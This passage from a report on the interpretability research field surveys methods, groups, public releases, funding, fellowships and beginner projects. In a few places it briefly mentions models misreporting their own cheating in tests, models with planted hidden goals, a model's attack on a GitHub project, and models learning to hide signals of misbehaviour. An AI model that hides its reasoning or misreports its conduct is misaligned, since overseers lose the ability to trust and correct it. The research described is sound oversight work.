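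One commenter on Gao's essay thinks its ambitious goal is unattainable because a person can't hold all the detail of a large model in their head. Even answering one question with certainty would require showing that nothing elsewhere in the network overturns the answer. If researchers settle for a good but uncertain argument, it is unclear how the ambitious aim differs from the pragmatic one. Researchers have not fully explained even the small networks that combine shuffles of five cards, which supports the objection.

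Another commenter defends Gao by arguing that most pragmatic methods find a signal of misbehaviour and then push against it, which makes the model more likely to hide the signal. With a full explanation, a developer could find the cause and fix that instead. This seems right, but no ambitious method yet explains a commercial model well enough to try it.

Goodfire is the company most committed to the ambitious aim. In *On optimism for interpretability*, it rejects the idea that AI has to be a black box and hopes for "intentionally designed systems". Cammarata's claim that most neurons have one main job has drawn attention from outside the field. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI has held talks with Goodfire in recent months about an acquisition or partnership, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly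 interested in Cammarata's work. Much of the strongest enthusiasm came from OpenAI staff who don't work on interpretability, judging by the reactions Zvi Mowshowitz collects in *I Can See Everything*.

### Whether safety metrics crowd out understanding

Some critics think pragmatic interpretability combines the drawbacks of both approaches. A team that works with activations needs more compute and engineering than one that writes prompts, but reviewers compare the two on the same safety metric. Whether a project continues will therefore probably depend on whether it beats a prompt, regardless of what it taught researchers about the model. Natural language autoencoders, for example, helped agents win auditing games, but nobody can trace a claim in the descriptions they produce to a particular part of the activation.

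Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, made a broader objection in a comment on the essay by Nanda and colleagues. He argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and would have done worse if they had considered only plans that would produce results within ten years. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind replied that most progress comes from modest improvements. Ngo thinks engineering work might reduce the risk from AI, but that relying on it means relying on luck. He wants scientific work that, if it succeeds, would let people know in advance that a system is safe. Shah thinks many practical methods could prevent a catastrophe even if nobody can be sure beforehand that they will.

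Nanda and colleagues partly accept the case for curiosity-driven research. They describe a project, supervised by Lindsey, in which Christina Lu's team spent a month or two asking what a chatbot's assistant character is, without a clear goal. The team eventually found a direction in activation space, now called the assistant axis, and only then applied it to measurable tasks, such as making a model harder to jailbreak. Nanda and colleagues admit that the project might have made no progress if the team had started by looking for a proxy task. Lindsey finds such tasks useful as a final check but not much help along the way.

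Google DeepMind's team sets a tighter limit. It explores freely for about two weeks, then looks for a task that would confirm what it has found, and drops the direction if there is no early evidence of success. Lu's project would probably have failed that check. But nobody counts the projects that would have wasted six months without the check, and the team's experience with autoencoders suggests there are quite a few. Nanda and colleagues exempt Lindsey's group from the strict limit because the group had good judgement and early access to new models, about which there was plenty left to discover.

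A proxy task can also measure understanding directly. Marks and colleagues ran an auditing game in which the task was to discover a model's hidden goal. A researcher can also predict which small change to a prompt will stop a model from deceiving, and then test the prediction. These metrics address much of the criticism, but not Ngo's, because finding goals that someone planted gives no assurance that a new model has no hidden goals.

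### Four smaller programmes

Barez and colleagues list four other research programmes besides the pragmatic and the ambitious.

Developmental interpretability studies how a model's abilities form during training. The non-profit group Timaeus, whose founders include Jesse Hoogland, leads much of this work. One of its main tools is the local learning coefficient, λ, which measures how complex a solution the network has found. Researchers look at how much room there is around the trained parameters, that is, how many nearby settings do almost as well. If the loss may rise by at most ε, that volume shrinks roughly in proportion to

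ε^λ

as ε gets smaller. Take a model with a single parameter *w* and the loss *w*². The settings with a loss below ε lie between −√ε and √ε, so λ is 1/2. With the loss *w*⁴, they lie between −ε^(1/4) and ε^(1/4), so λ is 1/4. When ε falls from 1 to 0.0001, the first range becomes 100 times narrower and the second only 10 times. The second solution needs less precise parameters and so counts as simpler. A sudden change in λ during training can show that the network has reorganised itself, even when the loss barely moves. Gao mentions this theory as one possible route to the ambitious aim, since it might explain why models generalise as they do.

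Interpretability across time looks for the causes of a model's behaviour in its training. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI and her colleagues set out the programme in 2026. One method it can use, TracIn, estimates how much a training example *z* affected the model's loss on a test question *q*. The model's parameters change a little at every training step, by an amount that depends on the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The estimate is

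influence = Σ η (∇loss(*z*) · ∇loss(*q*))

summed over saved versions of the model, where η is the size of the training step. If the gradients at one saved version are [1, 2] and [2, 0.5] and η is 0.1, that version adds 0.1 × (2 + 1) = 0.3, so training on *z* reduced the loss on *q*.

This work needs the training data, and preferably copies of the model saved during training. Most companies that release a model's parameters keep both private. EleutherAI's Pythia models and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models come with their data, so academics can do the research without a company's permission. But they can't use that research to explain a flaw in a commercial model, such as Mythos 5's attack on the GitHub project.

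Introspective interpretability trains or prompts models to explain themselves. Belinda Li, who works at MIT and Anthropic, is one of its leading researchers, and Lindsey has studied introspection in Claude. The approach depends on what Barez and colleagues call the privileged access hypothesis, that a model has better access to its own computations than an outside observer does. Researchers can test this by adding a steering vector for a concept they have chosen, asking the model whether it notices anything, and checking its answer. They need such checks because models often misreported their own cheating in AISI's tests.

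Automated interpretability uses AI agents to do the analysis, and no single group leads it. EleutherAI automated feature labelling, Goodfire's agents describe neurons, and Anthropic uses agents as auditors. Transluce, a non-profit founded by Jacob Steinhardt and Sarah Schwettmann, specialises in such tools. Barez and colleagues discuss the governance problems of automation and propose guardrails. An agent that invents a convincing explanation is a bigger problem if there are thousands of explanations and nobody has time to check them.

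### What the public releases show

In October 2026, Neuronpedia listed 35 releases. The table sorts them by main content and by the contributors the site credits. Most of the dictionaries are sparse autoencoders.

| Credited to | Dictionaries | Circuits and transcoders | Benchmarks | Other tools | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic staff and fellows | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Alibaba, Goodfire | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
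| Universities | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| EleutherAI and Apollo Research | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Named people, no organisation given | 12 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 14 |
| Anonymous, under review | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 23 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 35 |

Individuals made just over half of the dictionaries, and David Chanin made five of them. These individuals aren't all volunteers. Chanin works at Decode, and Andy Arditi made his persona dictionaries during a fellowship at Anthropic. Anthropic is credited with no dictionaries but with most of the newer kinds of tool, including the Jacobian lens, the natural language autoencoders, the assistant axis and a viewer for attention heads.

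The site also listed 40 models. Google made 18 of them and Alibaba 12, which is three quarters of the total. Anthropic made none, since it doesn't release its models' parameters. If Google and Alibaba stopped releasing theirs, outside researchers would soon have little to study except ageing models.

The list is a poor measure of effort. It gives one line each to the huge Gemma Scope 2 collection and to a single autoencoder that one person trained. It includes only work that visitors can browse, so it leaves out the probes that screen requests to Claude and Gemini, investigations inside companies, and most theory. It also omits software libraries such as TransformerLens and NNsight, even though many of the other projects would not exist without them.

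### People and money

Estimates of the number of people are rough. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, put the field at hundreds of researchers, up from a handful five years earlier. For 2025, the yearly Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* estimates 100 to 200 full-time staff on that agenda, and *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates 30 to 60 on pragmatic interpretability. On these figures, reverse engineering, the ambitious side, had about 1.7 to 6.7 times as many people as the pragmatic side.

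That would support Nanda and colleagues, who thought most of the field wasn't taking a pragmatic approach but found it hard to tell whether reverse engineering was overcrowded. But the categories are loose. Shallow Review's *Other interpretability* lists the same 30 to 60 staff and the same names as the pragmatic page, so it probably counts the same people again. The names include Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and the philosopher David Chalmers, neither of whom is likely to research interpretability full-time. Lee Sharkey appears under both reverse engineering and pragmatic interpretability. The figures also predate Anthropic's announcement, which probably moved the balance towards pragmatic work.

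Published output is another rough measure. On 1 December 2026, Anthropic's *Research* page listed 35 posts from its interpretability team, 50 from alignment and 39 from the group that tests models for dangerous abilities. A post may be a short note or a year's work, so the counts are a better guide to what Anthropic publishes than to where it spends its money.

Funding figures are even scarcer. According to Astral Codex Ten, "tens of millions of dollars" went into the field during the excitement over feature dictionaries. The $9 million for NDIF is one of the few large public grants for shared infrastructure. The large companies probably spend much more than any of these amounts on their own teams, including compute.

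### Who does which job

Anthropic has invented many of the methods that other groups now use, including circuit tracing, the Jacobian lens and natural language autoencoders. It has the models, the compute and an immediate use for the results. Universities and smaller organisations have contributed methods too. Jacob Dunefsky and colleagues built circuits from transcoders before Anthropic did, and OpenMOSS developed its own way to include attention in circuits.

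Fellows, academics and small organisations do most of the rebuilding of methods on open-weight models. Rebuilding can also improve a method. The teams that rebuilt circuit tracing found that they could skip a compute-intensive shuffling step that Anthropic considered necessary. Fellows also do much of the research that laboratory staff supervise, such as Lu's work on the assistant axis and several of the Google DeepMind team's examples.

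Academics do much of the summarising of the field. The January 2025 review by Sharkey and colleagues has six authors from Apollo Research, three from Anthropic and two from Google DeepMind. The survey by Barez and colleagues has 27 authors, of whom seven list an affiliation with the University of Oxford and only one, Li, lists a leading AI laboratory.

Small teams at Decode, EleutherAI and NDIF maintain the shared tools, with help from volunteers. Each new family of open models creates more work for them, since someone has to adapt the tools and train new dictionaries. Neuronpedia already hosts four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, from 2.5 to 3.6.

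Some useful work is not clearly any group's job. Johnny Lin found the errors in other people's libraries while testing his own. Few researchers have a reason to retrain someone else's dictionary with a different random seed or to check old feature labels. Arditi and Chen had little reason to finish their search for persona features once they knew of OpenAI's. Researchers also have little reason to use Gao's stricter tests, which take more effort to pass and bring less credit.

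Outsiders also can't check what companies report about their own closed models. Nanda and colleagues say their advice applies outside the AGI companies, since simple methods need less compute. But they prefer to study behaviour in frontier models, and they hold projects on toy models, very small language models and deliberately flawed models, which outsiders rely on heavily, to a higher standard. Stronger open-weight models help, but researchers who use them still can't see the transcripts from a company's reinforcement learning. Google DeepMind's team found some of its strangest examples in such transcripts, including one in which Gemini 3 Pro wrote "My trust in reality is fading".

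## How a newcomer can contribute

Much of the work that no group claims is small enough for one person. Laboratories create more of it whenever they publish a method, because first versions usually have weaknesses that anyone with an open model can study. For example, in July 2026 Anthropic published the Jacobian lens, which lists the words an activation makes a model more likely to produce. By mid-October, two further projects had improved it.

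### How the Jacobian lens got better

The original lens gave mostly noise in a model's early layers. In *R-Lens*, a post on the Alignment Forum (a discussion site for AI safety research), a team suspected that the noise came from how the lens is fitted. Fitting involves calculating backwards from the end of the model how much a small change at an early layer affects the output. The team thought that errors build up along the way, so they borrowed a correction from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique for explaining neural networks.

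Part of the correction concerns normalisation, where a model divides an activation by its own size. If an activation has a single entry, 4, normalisation turns it into 1. An entry of 4.1 also becomes 1, so the ordinary calculation gives a sensitivity of zero, as if the entry didn't matter. The R-lens treats the divisor as fixed at 4, which gives a sensitivity of 1/4.

The team tested this on questions with a known middle step. For "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the R-lens showed "Japan" at layer 2, and the Jacobian lens showed it only at layer 14. The R-lens was no better on the smallest models they tried, but its advantage grew with model size and was largest on the 284-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V4-Flash. On nearly all models, removing the directions the R-lens found also hurt accuracy more than removing the Jacobian lens's directions.

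Kola Ayonrinde led the work on the next version, the J++ lens, in the Anthropic Fellows Program, with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, in *Circuits Updates*). The original lens averages sensitivities over many positions in the text with equal weight, but some positions are very noisy. If nine positions have a sensitivity of 0.5 and a tenth has −20, the average is −1.55, which has the wrong sign. The J++ lens sorts activations into clusters, fits a separate table for each, and learns how much weight to give each table, which in practice mostly means discarding the bad clusters. It also includes the R-lens correction and filters out spurious words. In Ayonrinde and Lindsey's tests, it found the middle steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than either earlier lens. They released the code, the fitted lenses and a demo on Neuronpedia.

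Neither project needed access to Claude's internals. The R-lens required knowledge of a technique from a neighbouring field, a set of test questions, and hardware for some large models. Fitting the lenses took little data. According to *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, the released lenses for eight open models used 25 prompts each, while Anthropic had used a thousand. An outside reviewer who had replicated the main claims on an open model wrote in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* that even ten short prompts seemed to work well. The J++ lens was less of a beginner's project, since Ayonrinde had a fellowship and a mentor from the team that invented the method.

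### A month of basics, then projects

Neel Nanda has supervised many people's first papers in the field. In a guide for beginners that he last updated in September 2025, he advises them to learn the minimum and then learn the rest by doing research:

1. Spend at most a month of full-time work, about 200 hours, on the basics. Write a small transformer from scratch, and learn to use activation patching, linear probes and sparse autoencoders on a model such as GPT-2 Small.
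2. Spend two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each. Don't worry about whether they are original.
3. Move on to longer projects in sprints of one or two weeks. After each sprint, drop the project unless it looks really promising.

One of his exercises for the first month is to make a happiness vector. The learner has a language model write 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, makes a steering vector from them as in the medical chatbot example, and has another language model rate how happy the steered text sounds.

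Nanda warns most strongly against spending months reading papers before writing any code. He thinks people who can't decide whether the field suits them will learn more from a weekend project than from further reading. During short projects, he suggests changing approach after two hours without learning anything, and spending at least an hour afterwards reviewing what went wrong.

His timetable may be optimistic for people with less background, since he assumes basic Python and some machine learning, and the people he supervises have passed a demanding selection process. Some details have also aged, such as his recommendation of the Qwen3 models, since Neuronpedia now has tools for several newer families. His advice to avoid small refinements of sparse autoencoders still looks sound, given how sparse autoencoders performed against simpler methods.

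Nanda recommends learning the coding from ARENA, a set of tutorials whose interpretability chapter starts with building a transformer. The notebooks that Barez and colleagues published with their survey are a good next step because they reproduce key findings from the methods it covers.

### Fellowships and their terms

Newcomers can learn much faster with a mentor, and they usually find one through a fellowship. The best known is MATS, which runs programmes in Berkeley and London for people entering AI safety research. Anthropic runs the other large fellowship.

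| Programme | Terms | Places and outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| MATS, summer 2026 | 12 weeks; $15,000 stipend, $12,000 for compute, housing and meals | About 120 offers to about 2,200 applicants; about 75% of fellows usually continue for another 6 to 12 months |
| MATS, winter 2027 | 12 weeks from 19 January 2027; $19,200 stipend, up to $16,000 a month for compute on technical tracks | Closed to applications on 6 September 2026; 75% of alumni from before 2026 work in AI safety and security |
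| Nanda's own stream within MATS, summer 2026 | Five weeks online, then the full programme for some | About 32 places online; in the previous round about 8 people went on |
| Anthropic Fellows, autumn 2026 | Four months; $3,850 a week, about $15,000 a month for compute | Over 80% of the first group wrote papers; 25 to 50% of fellows in past groups got job offers from Anthropic |

The MATS terms come from the program's summer and winter announcements, and the application numbers come from MATS (2026), an analysis of how it selects people. The Anthropic figures come from Rumage (2026), *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*. Applicants to Anthropic's fellowship need fluent Python and permission to work in the United States, Britain or Canada, but no publications. Anthropic says that fellows mainly use outside infrastructure such as open models, so outsiders can build on most of their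 work.

The outcomes are hard to credit to the programmes alone, because someone chosen over 17 other applicants for a MATS place might well have found a job in the field anyway.

Nanda selects on research more directly than most. For the 2025 round, he asked applicants to spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, on an interpretability problem of their choice and then write up what they learned (*Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open*). DMANET's *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025) gives 23 December 2025 as the deadline for the next round. Applications for the rest of the summer programme closed on 18 January 2026, so anyone hoping to start in summer 2027 should probably check the dates now.

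In MATS's main empirical track, by contrast, applicants who pass the first stage may face a coding assessment of three to five hours before mentors read their applications, according to MATS. But MATS found that scores on an earlier coding test did not predict how mentors rated participants during the programme in any of three cohorts. Mentors only rate people who got in, which hides some of the effect of low scores. Even so, months of preparation for the assessment seem hard to justify. Streams for empirical interpretability gave a lot of weight to mathematics and research skills.

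SPAR also offers projects with named mentors. Its spring 2026 list goes well beyond interpretability, with projects on screening synthetic DNA orders and on surveys of AI researchers. PIBBSS, Pivotal and LASR Labs run programmes that include some interpretability.

### Work that needs doing

Neuronpedia's newsletters are a good place to find tasks because, since May 2026, they have marked some as opportunities to contribute. The people who take up this work range from ARENA students to established researchers.

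Replication is the most accessible way to contribute. While still working through ARENA, Zach Goldfine built MechInterp-Replication, a program that repeats published experiments on other models and can run on a MacBook. Lin and colleagues report that he used it to draft a replication of Anthropic's paper on emotion concepts, using six open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Lin and colleagues hope people will compare the program's results with replications done by hand, which would itself be a useful project.

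New open-weight models also need dictionaries. David Chanin has trained sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 4, and *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) credits Adam Karvonen with autoencoders for four sizes of Qwen3. Both are experienced, and the larger dictionaries take a lot of compute, but there are smaller jobs. Andy Xu trained a natural language autoencoder for a model with only 1.5 billion parameters. Neuronpedia found it surprisingly workable for simple concepts but couldn't get it to show the model planning a rhyme. Jacobian lenses take even less compute. In July, Neuronpedia offered them for 36 models, the largest a Llama with 70 billion parameters, and asked for more, especially for larger models and other families.

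People who like programming can repair or extend the shared libraries. For example, Chanin and colleagues explain that circuit-tracer can now draw graphs for any model in Hugging Face's Transformers library if somebody writes a short mapping specifying where that model's parts are. Davide Zani wrote InterpKit, which runs a steering experiment with one command. Lin published the scripts that compare interp-engine with other libraries, so a newcomer could run them on another model and report any disagreement, which takes more patience than research experience.

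Benchmarks are harder to build and probably more valuable. Lin and Chanin asked for reliable, hard-to-game tests of natural language autoencoders. A better test than the existing ones would need questions whose answers are in the activation and can't be guessed from the original text.

Lin and Chanin also have a result that nobody can explain. A verbaliser is trained on whole activations, but when they gave one the direction of a single autoencoder feature, it sometimes wrote a sensible label for the feature. They want somebody to run proper experiments and write up why this happens. Francesco Zaffino has started a notebook that compares these labels with the usual ones.

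Knowledge from another subject can help, as it did with the R-lens. Michael J. Kenney, whose day job is in the physical sciences and machine learning, took a method from systems biology that counts small, recurring patterns of connections in a network and applied it to attribution graphs. Lin and colleagues think AI agents are least likely to try such ideas on their own.

### A claim tested against its baseline

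The post *J-Lens* compares Anthropic's Jacobian lens with its forerunner, the logit lens, on GPT-2. The author, a beginner with an Intel Mac, scored each lens by how highly it ranked the word the model would go on to predict. The Jacobian lens did worse at all 11 layers of GPT-2 Small and at 22 of 23 layers of GPT-2 Medium. It also did worse at predicting the next five words, where it should have had an advantage.

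The author then tried to overturn the result. Fitting the Jacobian lens on five times as much data changed almost nothing. Excluding more of the early positions in each text improved its ranks by up to 20 times, which shows that a small setting can matter a lot, but the logit lens still performed better everywhere.

One attempt seemed to succeed because the Jacobian lens won at 7 of the 11 layers when the author kept only the largest 1% of its numbers. But across 60 prompts, the lens's top-ranked word was always one of nine, all of them filler such as commas and spaces. Common words are often the right prediction, so a lens can score well by always listing them. The author would have reported a false success if they had not looked at the actual words.

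A second post, *Anthropic's J-Lens*, also found the raw lens worse than the logit lens on GPT-2 Medium, but mixing in some of the logit lens improved it at every layer. At layer 12, the mixture scored 0.294 and the logit lens 0.275. These results come from one small model, one measure and some small samples.

Both posts scored the lenses on how well they predict text. Anthropic designed the Jacobian lens to find concepts that the model is using without saying them, and neither GPT-2 test measures this. A beginner could find out in a week whether the lens fails on small models or only looks bad when scored on text prediction.

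### A first project in five days

A newcomer could, for example, test on a small model whether the Jacobian lens finds the unspoken middle step of a two-step question more often than the logit lens does. Qwen3.5-4B is a reasonable choice because the R-lens team has already published a Jacobian lens and an R-lens for it. Its 4 billion parameters take up about 8 gigabytes, which fits on a free Google Colab machine.

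1. On the first day, load the model and the lens. Then replace the lens's tables with ones that change nothing. The output should now match the logit lens exactly, as it did when the author of the GPT-2 post ran this check. If it doesn't match, the code has a mistake.
2. On the second day, write 120 questions like the one about sushi, and note the middle word for each. Keep only the ones that the model answers correctly. Decide on the measure before looking at any results: a lens succeeds if the middle word is among its ten highest at a chosen token.
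3. On the third day, run both lenses at every layer. Also count how often the middle word from a *different* question appears in the top ten. If "Japan" turns up as often on questions about France, the lens is only listing popular words.
4. On the fourth day, test whether the model uses what the lens found. Remove the direction for the middle word, see how many answers change, and compare this with removing the direction for an unrelated word.
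5. On the fifth day, write it up.

Suppose 60 questions are left, and the Jacobian lens succeeds on 33 (55%) and the logit lens on 24 (40%). Whether chance could explain this difference depends on the questions where only one lens succeeds. If only the Jacobian lens succeeds on 15 and only the logit lens on 6, a fair coin flipped 21 times would give a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time. With twice as many questions and the same proportions, it would do so less than 1% of the time, so the second day's work is worth extending to more questions.

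The best of about 30 layers will score well partly by luck, so the learner can choose the layer using half of the questions and report its score on the other half.

The write-up should report how many questions the model got wrong, show some readings that failed, include the code, and explain what any AI assistant did. If the checks worked, the result is equally useful whether the Jacobian lens does better or worse than the method it is compared with.

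The computing costs very little. Reading activations for 120 short prompts takes minutes. Fitting a new lens would take longer. In *Anthropic's J-Lens*, fitting one with 100 prompts on GPT-2 Medium took 40 minutes on one L4, a modest data-centre GPU. Qwen3.5-4B has activations 2.5 times as long and about 11 times as many parameters, so 25 prompts should take roughly 40 × 0.25 × 2.5 × 11 = 275 minutes. At a guessed price of a dollar an hour, that comes to about $5. The largest expense is likely to be a subscription to a coding assistant.

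### Mistakes that beginners make

Some mistakes are technical. A model's activation on the first token of a prompt is usually abnormal and can distort an average, so Nanda advises leaving it out. A steering vector that does nothing at one strength may work well at another, so a single failed attempt is weak evidence that the vector doesn't work.

Other mistakes come from wanting a result. Nanda says beginners often become confident in an idea before they can recognise bad ones. He thinks better of people who publish a careful negative result than those who stretch a weak positive one. Repeating work on purpose is fine, but he also often sees newcomers do it by accident, which a search with a language model would now usually prevent.

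### What coding agents have changed

A non-developer wrote the GPT-2 post, using AI to help write all the code. Lin and colleagues say that starting a research project often takes only a few dollars and a good prompt. Goldfine's instructions for his replication program are a prompt to paste into a coding agent, which runs the replication and submits the result. Lin expects people to use interp-engine through agents as well. In 2025, Nanda noticed that the people he supervised had improved a lot within six months, and he credited much of the improvement to better language models.

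This makes working code weaker evidence that its author understands the problem. In response, the maintainers Lin and Chanin ask people who answer their calls for help to "use the AI as a copilot, not the director", rather than paste a task into an agent and send back the output. Lin and colleagues welcome replications in a standard format with validation, relevant data and figures. A contributor who can't explain why the output is right adds to the maintainers' work.

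Agents have also made good work harder to find. In April 2026 Neuronpedia opened Interpretability Explorer, a map of tools, papers and replications that anyone can add to. Sorting and checking its entries would be another useful job for a beginner, though it wouldn't bring much credit.

Fellowships are stricter about writing. On its *Summer 2025* page, MATS barred applicants from using language models for any part of the application unless a particular test allowed it, and said it might disqualify people who did. In its analysis of the 2026 round, MATS found that reviewers implicitly penalised applications with more AI-written text, and it recommended a clearer policy. Those applications may have scored lower partly because they were weaker in other ways. Applicants should follow the rules for each stage and write the answers themselves.

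### Whether there are enough places

MATS makes one offer for every 18 applicants, so it is fair to object that advice to newcomers mostly leads to disappointment. The odds for interpretability applicants are hard to know, because MATS also covers policy, security and other subjects, and some mentors are much more popular than others.

The number of places on training programmes is growing. MATS moved to three cohorts a year in 2026, when it ran its first autumn programme. The Anthropic fellowship began as a pilot for 10 to 15 people and now takes several groups a year. But more people are likely to apply too, so it is unclear whether an applicant's chances have improved.

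A rejection is also weaker evidence of ability than it seems. In three past cohorts, the information in applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings, so selectors must turn away many people who would have done well. MATS encourages people to reapply, and returning applicants do better than first-timers, mostly because more of them get through the early stages. Some of that advantage comes from persistence and some may come from real improvement, but MATS hasn't separated the two.

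Much of the work above doesn't require a place on a programme. Goldfine, Zani and Kenney published their tools without first getting into one, and Nanda considers public work the best credential for getting a mentor or a job. But people without a place usually have no regular mentor, and many can't afford months of unpaid research. Nanda suggests looking for collaborators at the same level, who are easier to find than mentors, and applying for grants such as Open Philanthropy's early-career funding.
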